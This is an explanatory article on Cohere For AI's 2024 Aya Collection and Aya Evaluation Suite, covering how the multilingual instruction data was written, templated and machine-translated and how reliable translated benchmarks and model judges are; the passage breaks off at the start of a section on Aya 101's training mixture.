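# The Aya Collection and the Aya Evaluation Suite (Cohere For AI, 2024)

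## Instruction data in many languages before February 2024, and what Cohere For AI released

The Aya Collection contains about 513 million prompts and answers in 114 languages for training language models to follow instructions. Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research lab of the AI company Cohere, released it in February 2024 along with the Aya Evaluation Suite, a set of 26,750 open-ended prompts for testing how well models respond in many languages. Software produced most of both releases by filling in templates and translating English text, and people wrote or corrected a small part.

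### Instruction tuning and why its data was English

A language model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text, after which it can do little more than continue a passage plausibly. Instruction tuning is further training that makes it respond to requests. The training data are pairs of a prompt, which is the request, and a completion, which is a good answer. Training adjusts the model so that the completion becomes a more likely response to the prompt. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that documents both releases, gives an example in Portuguese. The prompt asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The completion names Salvador, then adds that the city dates from 1549, was Brazil's first capital and has famous colonial architecture. Thousands of such pairs should teach the model to answer questions in full sentences and in the language of the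 person who asked, more than they teach it individual facts.

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on an open model for 46 languages, cites earlier work in which models tuned on a wide mixture of tasks also did well on tasks outside that mixture, so the breadth of the data matters as well as its size.

In early 2024 most instruction data was in English. Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 pairs generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was entirely in English, and Meta's tuning data for its Llama 2 model was 90% English. According to Cohere For AI's brochure *The Aya Movement at a glance*, 73% of instruction datasets were primarily English. The makers of these datasets came from a handful of countries, and what multilingual work there was had gone mostly into the raw text for the first stage of training. Research groups also had difficulty reaching fluent speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital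 text or labelled data. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, described the result to VentureBeat as a data "cliff" outside English.

### Three ways to get data in other languages

The most direct method is to have people write the pairs. Fluent speakers produce natural wording and ask about things that matter where they live. Telugu volunteers on the Aya project added as many poems as they could find in Sathakam, a traditional verse form that chatbots handle badly. But writing is slow, and some languages have far more willing writers than others. OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort with more than 13,500 contributors, collected over 10,000 dialogues, 42.8% of them in English. Human-written answers can also be wrong. The sample on the official data card for Aya's human-written pairs asks "What day is followed by Saturday?" and gives the answer "Saturday is followed by Sunday," though the correct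 answer is Friday.

Templates take far less work. Researchers have already built many labelled datasets, such as news articles with their headlines, and a template is a sentence pattern with slots that turns each row into a prompt and a completion. For example, the pattern "Generate an article for the given headline", with the headline in the slot, makes a prompt, and the article is the completion. A few patterns can yield millions of pairs, and if the dataset is in Amharic or Thai, the text in the slots is too. But the same few instructions recur throughout the data, the tasks are limited to those that already had datasets, and many of the answers are only a word or two long.

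Machine translation reaches the most languages, because it needs only a translation system that covers the target language. It can also carry over the kind of conversational requests that older labelled datasets lack. But the translator's errors enter the training data, and even a correct translation may follow English phrasing too closely to sound natural. Translation also leaves foreign content in place, so a Hausa dataset may contain questions about American tax forms.

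### The datasets available in early 2024

Singh and colleagues tabulated the main instruction datasets of the time. These are the rows most relevant for comparison. They include P3, an English template collection, because xP3 was developed from it.

| Dataset | Pairs | Languages | English share | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 12 million | 1 | 100% | Templates |
| xP3 | 81 million | 46 | 39% | Templates |
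| Okapi | 158,000 | 26 | 45% | Machine translation |
| Bactrian-X | 3.4 million | 52 | 2% | Machine translation and model-generated text |
| Aya Dataset | 204,114 | 65 | 2% | Human writing and editing |
| Aya Collection | 513 million | 114 | 3.5% | Templates and machine translation |

xP3, the Crosslingual Public Pool of Prompts, was the largest of the predecessors and the closest in design. Participants in BigScience, an open research collaboration, had written more than 2,000 templates at a series of hackathons. The makers of xP3 extended that work to 83 datasets and 16 kinds of task. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports that models tuned on xP3 beat models tuned on P3 even on English tasks, which the paper puts down to the greater number of prompts and datasets. The weak point was the instructions, which stayed in English whatever the language of the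 text in the slots. A variant called xP3mt used machine translation to put them into the language of the dataset, and this brought a slight improvement when users gave instructions in languages other than English.

The number of different requests in Bactrian-X is closer to 67,000 than to its total of 3.4 million pairs. Its makers took Alpaca's 52,000 requests and Dolly, a set of about 15,000 English prompts and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote in 2023, and ran them through Google Translate. Sixty-seven thousand requests in 52 languages make roughly 3.5 million pairs, which is about the size of the whole dataset. The Aya Collection's pair count calls for the same caution, because much of the collection consists of the same English examples in many languages.

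Some entries in the original table are rough. It describes xP3 as templates over English datasets, although the paper says elsewhere that xP3 added 28 multilingual ones. The table also lists Okapi as 45% English, but fully translating an English set into 26 languages would leave English at around 4%. Either the translation was partial or the row mixes two ways of counting. The overall picture probably still holds. Taking the figures at face value, xP3 held about 49 million pairs in languages other than English, Okapi and Bactrian-X together held about 3.4 million, and the Aya Collection holds about 495 million. None of the three earlier datasets had a large number of requests that speakers wrote in their own languages.

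### The Aya project

Cohere For AI set out to collect such requests. The lab, which has called itself Cohere Labs since April 2025, says that it started in June 2022 as a revival of For AI, a volunteer research group from 2017, and that two of the group's founding members had since co-founded Cohere. The Aya project began in January 2023 among the lab's community of outside researchers. "Aya" means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana.

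The organisers built a website, the Aya Annotation Platform, where anyone fluent in a language could sign up and contribute from a computer or a phone. Most accounts give the number of registered users, which was 2,997 people in 119 countries, but the paper's data cards list 2,007 actual contributors from 110 countries. India had the most registered users, with 346. Contributors were volunteers who earned points on a public leaderboard and, from 500 contributions upwards, certificates and project clothing. Eighty-four native speakers served as "Language Ambassadors", who recruited others and dealt with problems specific to their language, and six regional leads coordinated them. Burmese started strongly with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

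Data collection ran from May to December 2023, according to Cohere For AI's web page for the dataset, *Aya Dataset*. (The paper's data card gives June as the start, but its main text gives a length of eight months, which fits May.) Volunteers could write a new pair from scratch, edit an existing one, or rate another volunteer's edit. The existing pairs were machine translations, templated data, xP3 examples and other volunteers' work. The guidelines asked for full sentences without spelling mistakes and ruled out text from language models in new pairs.

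Halfway through, the organisers introduced a ranking formula, the Aya Score, to reward quality as well as volume:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

Here E is the number of pairs a volunteer edited, and Q is the average rating that peers gave those edits, from 1 to 5, where 3 means no noticeable difference from the original. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer wrote, and T₊ / T is the share of those reviewed that got a thumbs-up. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 200 new pairs with 80% approval would score 100 + 160 = 260. If the edits had averaged 3, they would have added nothing to the score. Completions became markedly longer after the change, as the organisers wanted. But length is only a weak sign of quality, as the correlation between a pair's length and its approval rate was 0.27 across the dataset.

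The resulting Aya Dataset contains 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote 138,844 from scratch. The other 65,270 are edits, which the organisers kept only if at least five characters had changed. Of these edits, 43,641 are revisions of pairs that volunteers had written on the platform. The release also keeps every original, so a fair number of pairs appear in two versions. The remaining 21,629 edits are corrections of translated, templated or xP3 material.

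Coverage across the 65 languages is uneven. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 contributors, but twelve languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one volunteer each. In those languages, one person's style, interests and mistakes strongly affect the data. One contributor, who submitted 3,684 pairs in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, misunderstood the format and submitted passages of text with their continuations instead of requests with answers.

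Volunteers still rated the human-written material well above the alternatives. The average approval rate was about 81% for new pairs and about 50% for xP3, the lowest of the groups they judged. The gap may overstate Aya's advantage somewhat, because the raters came from the same pool as the writers and both followed guidelines that favoured long answers, but it is large enough that a real difference seems likely.

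### What came out in February 2024

Cohere For AI published the data on 13 February 2024, alongside Aya 101, a model trained partly on it. Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) reported the release that day. The data is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Singh and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version of their paper in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

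Some of the launch publicity did not clearly distinguish human-written data from machine-generated data. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote on X of "human demonstrations across 100+ languages", but the human-written pairs cover 65. Axios and SiliconANGLE's *Cohere for AI unveils Aya, a multilingual open-source AI with 101 languages* (2024) gave 67, which the paper does not support. VentureBeat described all 513 million pairs as annotations, but the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Aya* that the announcement's wording suggested data that was "mostly automatically generated".

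The figures support Willison's point. According to the paper, the Aya Dataset is the only part of the Aya Collection that is entirely human-annotated. Its 204,114 pairs make up about 0.04% of the Collection's 513,579,625, or roughly one pair in 2,500. The rest comes from 44 datasets that volunteers and researchers reformatted with templates and 19 that they translated with a machine translation model. Fluent speakers wrote many of the templates, in 74 languages according to *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper on Aya 101, but they did not write the individual pairs for this purpose.

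The Aya Dataset also supplies one of the three test sets in the Evaluation Suite. The organisers randomly chose 250 of the newly written pairs in each of seven languages as a test split of 1,750 pairs, which leaves about 202,000 for training. Anyone who trains on the dataset and then tests on the suite has to leave the test pairs out of training. The other two test sets are machine translations of material from Dolly, one of which people corrected.

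All three releases can still be downloaded. Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* lists them under the lab's new name, along with a second copy of the Collection that sorts the same pairs by language for users who want only one or a few languages.

The same language counts appear with different meanings. The translated data cover 101 languages, or 114 if dialects, such as the regional forms of Arabic, are counted separately. The Collection as a whole also covers 114, but here the count is of languages, consisting of the 101 and others from templated datasets, such as Ngaju and Toba Batak, two languages of Indonesia. Adding the Aya Dataset brings the total to 115, the number in Cohere For AI's brochure, while the paper's Collection statistics exclude that dataset and so give 114. The machine-translated test set also has a count of 115, which includes 114 translated varieties and the English originals.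 The 101 in the name of the Aya 101 model refers to the languages in its base model's original training text, which overlap with the 101 translation languages but are not identical to them.

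## How the Aya Collection was built

Everything in the Collection except the Aya Dataset began as an existing dataset. Of these datasets, 44 were templated and 19 were translated. Five of them, including the trivia set Mintaka, were both templated and translated.

### Templates

The organisers asked members of the Aya community to write templates for datasets in languages they knew well, using an existing tool, PromptSource. Contributors wrote instructions in the dataset's language and, if that was not English, in English too. The organisers then checked the templates and converted the datasets.

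Mintaka shows how this works. It has trivia questions in nine languages, each with an answer and a category. Suppose one row contains the Spanish question "¿Cuál es la capital de Perú?", the answer "Lima" and the category "geography". Singh and colleagues list seven templates for Mintaka, and three of them would turn this row into the following pairs:

| Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|
| What is the correct answer to this question: ¿Cuál es la capital de Perú? | The correct answer to the question is Lima |
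| What category is this question from: ¿Cuál es la capital de Perú? | The category from which the question comes is geography |
| cual es el tema principal de esta pregunta: ¿Cuál es la capital de Perú? | geography |

The first two prompts put an English instruction around a Spanish question. This is realistic, since people often use English to ask about text in another language. But the completions are in English too, so these pairs also teach a model to answer a Spanish question in English when the instruction is in English. The third prompt is entirely in Spanish, though it lacks the accent on "cuál" and the opening question mark. An error like this recurs in every pair the template produces. One of the Turkish templates also has "Eger" for "Eğer" ("if").

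Singh and colleagues describe the Collection as the first broad effort to have fluent speakers write prompts in their own languages for existing datasets. Much of the templated data fits this description. Even Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy, has its own instructions for translating to and from Italian and English. But some of the datasets with the widest language coverage have templates only in English, a weakness they share with xP3. These include AfriSenti (tweets in nine languages used in Africa), MasakhaNEWS (news in 16 languages, most of them African) and NusaX (short texts from Indonesia in 12 languages).

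Good templates can also make a dataset more useful. FarsTail is a Persian dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task that normally has one-word answers. With its templates, the model instead writes a sentence that follows from a text or contradicts it. With the Telugu poetry templates, the model explains the meaning of a poem, writes a poem with a given meaning, or completes an unfinished poem.

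Other templates add only superficial length or variety. A Hindi summarisation dataset has 35 templates, which combine five ways of asking for a summary with seven ways of presenting it. The Tamil data includes the Thirukkural, a classical work of 1,330 couplets. One template for questions about a couplet's meaning adds the same long paragraph about the book's structure and reputation to every answer. Completions in this dataset average 542 characters, which greatly overstates how much a model can learn from each one.

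The reliance on existing datasets also favours the larger languages. *Aya Model* reports that high-resource languages supplied 85.3% of the 18.9 million templated pairs used to train Aya 101, and low-resource languages only 5.2%. Singh and colleagues, however, compared the number of templated pairs in each language with its number of Wikipedia pages and concluded that languages with few pages were not at a disadvantage. The two findings can both be true if a few small languages did well because someone found and templated a dataset for them, while most pairs were still in the large languages. The training mixture also left out some low-resource languages that Aya 101 does not cover, so the full templated data may be somewhat more balanced.

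### Translation

Cohere For AI translated 19 datasets, which gave every language the same material. It took them from xP3, Dolly, the Flan Collection (a large set of templated tasks) and a few other sources, preferring varied tasks and long completions. Nine are question-answering datasets. Dolly was the main source of open-ended requests, such as brainstorming and creative writing.

The translation model was No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages. Cohere For AI used the version with 3.3 billion parameters. NLLB had learned from pairs of single sentences, and its output tended to break off early when the input was a whole paragraph. The team therefore used this procedure:

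1. A script splits the English text into sentences.
2. NLLB translates each sentence on its own.
3. The script joins the translated sentences back together.
4. A filter removes any example whose translation contains the marker NLLB produces for text it cannot represent.

This solves the problem of missing text, but NLLB now translates each sentence without the surrounding ones. In a French translation of "The letter is on the desk. It has no stamp," the word "it" should be "elle" because the word for letter is feminine, but the second sentence alone doesn't show that. Politeness is a similar problem. Languages such as Japanese and Yoruba require a choice between formal and informal wording, which NLLB makes separately for each sentence.

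Translation errors sometimes make a prompt meaningless. One Dolly question is "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small freshwater fish, but NLLB translated the options into the Spanish for "discouraged or tired". Splitting the text at the question mark may have caused the error by separating the options from the word "fish".

Translation probably makes some tasks worse even when each sentence is translated correctly. In several of the question-answering datasets, the answer is a phrase copied from a passage. If NLLB translates a name one way in the passage and another way in the answer, the answer no longer appears in the passage. Another of the 19 datasets consists of jokes with explanations, and an explanation of an English pun makes little sense if the pun is lost in translation.

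The filter in the last step would not catch any of these errors, because it checks only for the marker and passes a fluent sentence even if the meaning is wrong. The team looked at some of the output and excluded two varieties because their translations had serious errors: Standard Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) in Arabic script. That left 101 languages, or 114 varieties, in the translated data.

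Translation makes the data much larger. For example, translating Dolly's 15,000 pairs into 114 varieties gives about 1.7 million pairs before filtering. *Aya Model* reports 1.6 million translated Dolly pairs for the 93 languages it used. This is more than 93 × 15,000, or 1.4 million, presumably because some of those languages appear in several varieties.

The other datasets were also translated in full, so translations make up nearly all of the Collection. The 18.9 million templated pairs in *Aya Model* allow a rough estimate of the share, but they exclude ten of the 44 templated datasets, languages that Aya 101 does not cover, and material that might overlap with its tests. If these exclusions removed very little, about 96% of the Collection's 513 million pairs are translations. If they removed two-thirds of the templated data, there were about 57 million templated pairs in full, and the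 translated share is 89%.

Dividing the translated pairs by 114 gives about 4 million different English examples. The instructions are even more repetitive, since *Aya Model* counts 22 instruction templates across the 19 translated datasets. A developer therefore gains little variety by using every translation of every example. The makers of Aya 101 drew a separate random sample of up to 3,000 examples from most datasets for each language, so that the languages would contribute different examples.

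### How good the translations were

Singh and colleagues did not measure the quality of the translated training data directly. They relied on published results for NLLB on FLORES, a benchmark of sentences with human translations in 200 languages. The measure was ChrF++, which compares a machine translation with the human one by counting the short sequences of characters and words that they share:

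ChrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the proportion of sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, and R is the proportion of sequences in the human translation that also occur in the machine one. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters and one or two words. R has more weight, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something does. For example, if P is 0.5 and R is 0.4, the score is 41.7.

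For translation from English into the Aya languages, the average score was 48.17, with a range from 10.9 to 69.6. Singh and colleagues interpret this "optimistically" as good enough for their purposes. For many languages that seems reasonable. A good translation loses points whenever its wording differs from the reference, so a score of 48 does not mean that 52% of the translation is wrong. Comparisons between languages are also rough, since word length and grammar affect the score. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain a score near 11. The paper sets no minimum score for including a language, and the only reason it gives for the two exclusions is the team's inspection of the output.

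The FLORES figures probably also overstate the quality of the Collection's translations. They are for single sentences, which NLLB was trained to translate, so they do not reflect the problems that arise when software splits a paragraph and rejoins it. They also do not measure how well NLLB handles jokes, dialogue or trivia questions. *Aya Model* notes a systematic tendency towards "translationese", the unnaturally literal wording that translation can produce, but this was an informal observation without a count.

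The volunteers provided more direct evidence by giving existing pairs a thumbs up or a thumbs down on the annotation platform before deciding whether to edit them. Singh and colleagues calculated the approval ratio, the share of votes that were thumbs up, for the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes. Every translated dataset in this group scored above 0.5, which was roughly the average for xP3. Volunteers therefore did not find translated data consistently worse than templated data or xP3.

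A ratio above 0.5 is a low bar, however, since it allows thumbs down on almost half the pairs. Twenty votes are also very few. If ten are positive, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The ratios combine all languages, so a dataset could do well because of its French and Portuguese versions while its Kurdish version was unusable. Languages without active volunteers had no votes.

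It is also unclear how much the votes reflect translation quality. The guidelines asked for complete sentences, so volunteers may have rejected correctly translated answers for being only one word long. Singh and colleagues describe Dolly, the most conversational of the translated datasets, as an addition to the datasets that volunteers edited, so it may not have been part of the exercise.

The translated part of the Aya Collection contains NLLB's raw output. Volunteers' 7,757 corrections to translated pairs went into the Aya Dataset instead.

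### Short answers and licences

Singh and colleagues set out several rules for choosing datasets. One was to exclude any that might give single-word answers, and another was to include only those with permissive licences, which allow people to modify and redistribute the data. Their own tables show exceptions to both. These are ten of the 19 translated datasets, in order of completion length:

| Dataset | Average prompt (characters) | Average completion (characters) | Licence listed |
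|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | 308 | 6 | Custom, with attribution |
| Flan-lambada | 232 | 7 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Flan-unified-QA | 281 | 13 | Apache 2.0 |
| NQ-Open | 68 | 14 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| HotpotQA | 129 | 15 | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| MLQA-en | 819 | 20 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| PIQA | 304 | 100 | Unknown |
| Flan-CoT-submix | 239 | 160 | Unknown |
| Dolly | 427 | 357 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| Flan-GEM-wiki-lingua | 1,732 | 572 | CC BY-NC-SA 3.0 |

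Six of the 19 translated datasets have average completions of 20 characters or fewer. Completions are short in PAWS-Wiki because the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in Flan-lambada because the task is to supply the last word of a passage. Flan-lambada is a particularly odd choice for translation, because the last word of an English sentence often belongs elsewhere in languages with a different word order.

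The rule about short answers seems to have been treated as a preference. Some templates follow its spirit, such as one for Dutch film reviews that puts the label into a short sentence like "De recensie is positief" ("The review is positive"). Short answers also do not dominate the translated data, at least in the sample used for Aya 101, where completions averaged 219 characters, compared with 501 in the Aya Dataset. Still, anyone who wants a model to give full answers would be wise to leave out the datasets with the shortest answers.

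The licences matter more for companies. The Collection's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but one of its datasets, Flan-GEM-wiki-lingua, has a non-commercial licence. Six other datasets, including Dolly, have "share-alike" licences (marked SA), under which anyone who publishes an adapted version, including a translation, must use the same or a compatible licence. Cohere For AI could choose the terms for its own contribution, but it probably could not remove the original publishers' conditions.

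Part of the problem may be poor record-keeping. PIQA's licence is "Unknown" in the table of translated datasets, but the paper's list of xP3 datasets gives it the permissive Academic Free License. CNN-Daily-Mail, a news dataset, is under Apache 2.0 in the table of translated datasets but "Unknown" in the xP3 list. Wiki-split, a dataset for breaking up long sentences, has a share-alike licence in its translated form but not in its templated form. Aya 101's developers also gave priority to permissive licences, yet their training mixture included data from all 19 translated datasets.

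The Collection's data card lists its maintenance plan as "No updates planned", so users have to check the original licences themselves. Cohere Labs offers the original version in folders by source dataset, so users can fairly easily leave out a dataset with unsuitable terms or very short answers.

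## The Aya Evaluation Suite and the reliability of translated tests

In most multilingual tests in early 2024, a model chose an option or labelled a sentence, and a script compared its answer with an answer key. The tests that asked for longer text covered particular tasks, such as translation and summarisation. Singh and colleagues built the Aya Evaluation Suite to test the more open-ended requests that people make of chatbots, such as brainstorming and planning.

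### Scoring answers without an answer key

A question like "Is art useless?" has no correct answer, so evaluators usually give the same prompt to two models, and a judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. Researchers often report the difference between the two models' win rates. If one model wins 100 of 200 prompts, loses 64 and ties 36, the win rates are 50% and 32%, a difference of 18 percentage points.

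The judge can be a person or, more cheaply, another language model. Model judges agree only loosely with people. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) had four models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots, and measured how well the models agreed with users' votes. They used 200 pairs in each of 18 languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best judge overall, GPT-4o, reached 0.28. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the voters, who declared a tie in 27% to 43% of the 2024 comparisons, depending on the language. The wording of the judge's instructions and the order of the answers also changed the results.

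Sample size is another problem. If two models are equally good and there are no ties, a test of 200 prompts can still show one leading by up to 14 percentage points by chance (the 95% margin of error). A comparison needs more prompts when the models are closer in quality. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared two models of similar size, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to tell them apart, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

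### The three test sets

| Set | Origin of the prompts | Languages | Prompts per language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated | Written by Aya volunteers | 7 | 250 | 1,750 |
| Machine-translated | Dolly, translated by NLLB | 101 | 200 per version | 23,800 |
| Human-edited | The same translations, corrected | 6 | 200 | 1,200 |

For the human-annotated set, the organisers considered only languages with at least 2,000 newly written pairs, so that enough would remain for training. From these they chose seven languages with a mix of scripts and families: English, Portuguese, Simplified Chinese, Standard Arabic, Turkish, Telugu and Yoruba. Only Telugu and Yoruba are low-resource.

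These prompts are the most natural in the suite, but they are a random sample of what volunteers wrote, so not all of them are open-ended or specific to a culture. The example in Cohere For AI's data card, *Aya Evaluation Suite* (2024), is "What day is known as Star Wars Day?" Each language also has its own questions, so a model may do better in Turkish than in Yoruba because the Turkish questions are easier.

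The Dolly sets avoid this problem because they use the same 200 prompts in every language. The machine-translated set has 23,800 rows including the English originals, which makes 119 versions. The paper gives the number as 115, and neither it nor the data card explains the difference. Some languages probably appear in two scripts. The card has language codes for 113 varieties, and NLLB supports a second script for six of them (Acehnese, Banjar, Central Kanuri, Tamasheq, Kashmiri and Chinese), which would bring the total to 119.

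### The Dolly filter

The organisers began with 500 English prompts sampled across Dolly's task categories. Two reviewers looked for prompts that relied on knowledge of a particular place or culture, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected "Why is NFL football called football when players use their hands mainly?" and kept "Is art useless?" A question about a specific country could stay if the prompt supplied the facts, as with one about the history of a Danish ministerial post that came with a reference text.

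This makes the test fairer across languages, but it leaves local knowledge untested. A model could answer all 200 prompts well in Hausa and still know nothing about Nigerian schools, food or law, because the filter removed American content without adding any Hausa content. Employees of one American company wrote the remaining prompts in 2023. Only the human-annotated set has prompts from speakers of other languages, and it covers few of those languages.

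The reviewers also worked on the English text, so they could miss prompts that depend on English words. They missed a question that asks whether "Bleak or Weary" is a species of fish. Bleak is a fish, but neither option is one in NLLB's Spanish version, so the judge has no good basis for choosing between two models' answers. It might prefer an answer that confidently picks an option over one that points out the problem.

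An editor corrected the options to "Alburno o Cansado", which names the fish correctly but makes the question easier. In English, both words are ordinary adjectives, and the reader has to know that a bleak is also a fish. In Spanish, "cansado" means "tired", so the reader can find the answer by elimination. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts do not transfer well even when the translation is correct.

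### What the editors changed

Cohere paid annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct the translated prompts in six languages. It told them to match the meaning of the English, fix the grammar and remove unnatural phrasing left by translation, with as few changes as possible. A second annotator checked each result. The annotators corrected only the prompts, so this set has no reference answers.

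Singh and colleagues measured the amount of correction with HTER, the number of word edits as a percentage of the words in the corrected text:

HTER = 100 × word edits / words in the corrected text

The last column below estimates HTER for the edited prompts alone. It is the overall HTER divided by the share of prompts edited, assuming edited and unedited prompts are about equally long.

| Language | Prompts edited | HTER, all prompts | HTER, edited prompts (estimate) |
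|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 41.0% | 10.78 | 26 |
| French | 84.5% | 5.56 | 7 |
| Hindi | 60.0% | 6.16 | 10 |
| Russian | 86.5% | 37.43 | 43 |
| Serbian | 72.5% | 9.06 | 12 |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 9.13 | 12 |

A prompt counts as edited if the annotator changes even one word, while HTER depends on how many words changed. The French annotators edited most prompts, but changed only about one word in 15 in those they edited. Arabic had the fewest edited prompts, but annotators changed about a quarter of the words in them.

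The Russian figure is so high that it may reflect the annotators as much as NLLB. Only three or four people worked on each language, and a strict editor will rewrite a sentence that another would accept. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect in *Global MMLU*, for which people corrected machine-translated exam questions. Professionals edited 38.5% of them and volunteers edited 17.7%. The researchers attribute differences in edit rates mainly to time and resources rather than translation quality.

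Even so, annotators corrected at least two-fifths of the prompts in each of the six languages. All six are high-resource, and NLLB generally does worse in languages with less data. Errors are therefore probably more common in many of the other machine-translated versions, which nobody has corrected.

Singh and colleagues advise anyone who uses the machine-translated set to also report results on one of the human-made sets. This is good advice, but the two human-made sets together cover only 12 languages. For the other 89 or so, a developer can use a human-made set in a different language to check the test method, but cannot check the translations this way.

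### How far to trust translated tests

Machine translation often works well for tests with fixed answers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) translated four such tests into 198 languages with the same version of NLLB that Cohere For AI used. In these tests, a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether one sentence follows from another, which cause or effect is more plausible, or how a story ends. For the languages that already had human translations, they compared the scores of several models, including Aya 101, on the human and machine translations.

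The average gap was small, although the paper gives it as under 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6% in another. Each model mostly did well in the same languages on the human translations as on the machine translations, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.99 depending on the model and test.

Some individual gaps were much larger. On the story test, Aya 101 scored 94% in Spanish with both the human and the machine translation, but in Basque, Burmese and Russian it scored eight points lower with the machine translation. Sometimes the machine version was easier. On the cause-and-effect test in Quechua, XLM-R, an older model, scored 49% on the human version and 59% on the machine version. Guessing would give 50%.

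Rajaee and colleagues also tried removing items in which a judge model found more than two major translation errors. By their figures, this left Aya 101's gap unchanged in 19 of 35 combinations of test and language and widened it in four, so automatic filtering doesn't look like a reliable fix.

The comparison with human translations was possible in only 25 languages. Translation quality is also lower for rarer languages. NLLB's average ChrF++ was 52.5 for the languages with the most text in XLM-R's training data and 40.3 for those with none. The good results may therefore not extend to the languages where developers most need translated tests.

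Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied exam, science and maths questions that the commercial system DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one Slovenian maths problem, the translation changed feet to metres, which invalidated the calculation. The researchers had language models mark the errors in 651 translated questions. They compared how often eight other models correctly answered questions with and without errors, adjusting for whether each model could answer the English original.

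An answer was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be correct when the translation contained an error. GPT-5.2, the annotator that agreed best with professional translators, found errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers analyzed. These figures imply that errors lowered the overall score by about 4 points.

Thellmann and colleagues also conclude that translation errors barely affect the ranking of models, but their analysis gives this limited support. Their statistical model has a single error effect for all eight models, so removing the errors raises every score together and can hardly change the order. Testing whether errors lower some models' scores more than others would require estimating a separate effect for each model.

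A well-translated test can also cover the wrong material. For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English. They judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

The researchers then ranked 14 models separately on the culture-dependent and neutral questions, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. On the culture-dependent questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the neutral questions. Some of this difference is expected, because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine its ranking. Even so, the best model on the filtered Dolly prompts may not be the best on local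 subjects.

The most direct evidence on open-ended prompts comes from an experiment with the suite. Kreutzer and colleagues took the human-written prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish and used four systems to translate them into another language and back. They then used GPT-4o to compare Aya Expanse 8B, a later Cohere model, with Google's Gemma 2 9B on both the original and the retranslated prompts.

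Aya Expanse led by 0.18 on the original prompts, and the paper says that translation increased this to 0.32 on average across languages. That increase of 0.14 seems to apply to only one of the translators:

| Translator | Quality score of the retranslated prompts | Increase in Aya Expanse 8B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.65 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 92.80 | 0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | 0.14 |
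| NLLB | 90.03 | 0.06 |

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse performs better on translated wording because it was trained on such text. This is plausible, but translation quality does not fully explain the results. The prompts translated by NLLB had the lowest quality score, but their effect was less than half that of the prompts translated by Aya Expanse 32B. Aya Expanse 8B may have had an extra advantage on the 32B prompts because a larger model from its own family had phrased them. The size of the effect on the Dolly sets is also uncertain, because those prompts were translated once rather than twice.

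Still, the experiment shows that a translated test may favour models trained on translated data, a bias that the fixed-answer studies could easily miss. The machine-translated set is reasonable for finding languages in which a model fails badly, for instance by replying in English. It is a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores, especially if only one was trained on data like the Aya Collection.

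### Use of the suite since 2024

The suite did not become a common standard. Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed which tests developers reported for open multilingual models and found that the most popular tests of generated text were for translation, maths and news summaries. These tasks have better-defined answers than open-ended requests. The survey also found that laboratories rarely adopt other laboratories' new tests. Researchers still used the human-written prompts in 2025, for the retranslation experiment.

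Cohere's researchers used a newer test, mArenaHard, for comparisons of Aya Expanse. It has 500 prompts in 23 languages. Other tests cover more languages, including MultiQ with 137 and PolyWrite with 240. All three rely on machine translation, so they add prompts or languages without solving the problems above. SeaBench, a set of 300 prompts, has material written directly in the languages it tests, but it covers only three.

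The human-annotated set therefore remains unusual, though it is ageing. Cohere For AI released the prompts and answers openly in February 2024, so newer models may well have been trained on them, and the data card lists no planned updates.

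## What models trained on the Aya Collection showed, 2024 to 2026

Aya 101's developers trained versions of the model, which was released with the data, on different proportions of translated, templated and human-written pairs, so their experiments tested the Collection in detail as training material.

### The training mixture of Aya 101

Aya 101 is a tuned version of mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters whose training text covered 101 languages. Stronger open models existed by 2024, but they supported far fewer languages, and adding a language during instruction tuning is hard.

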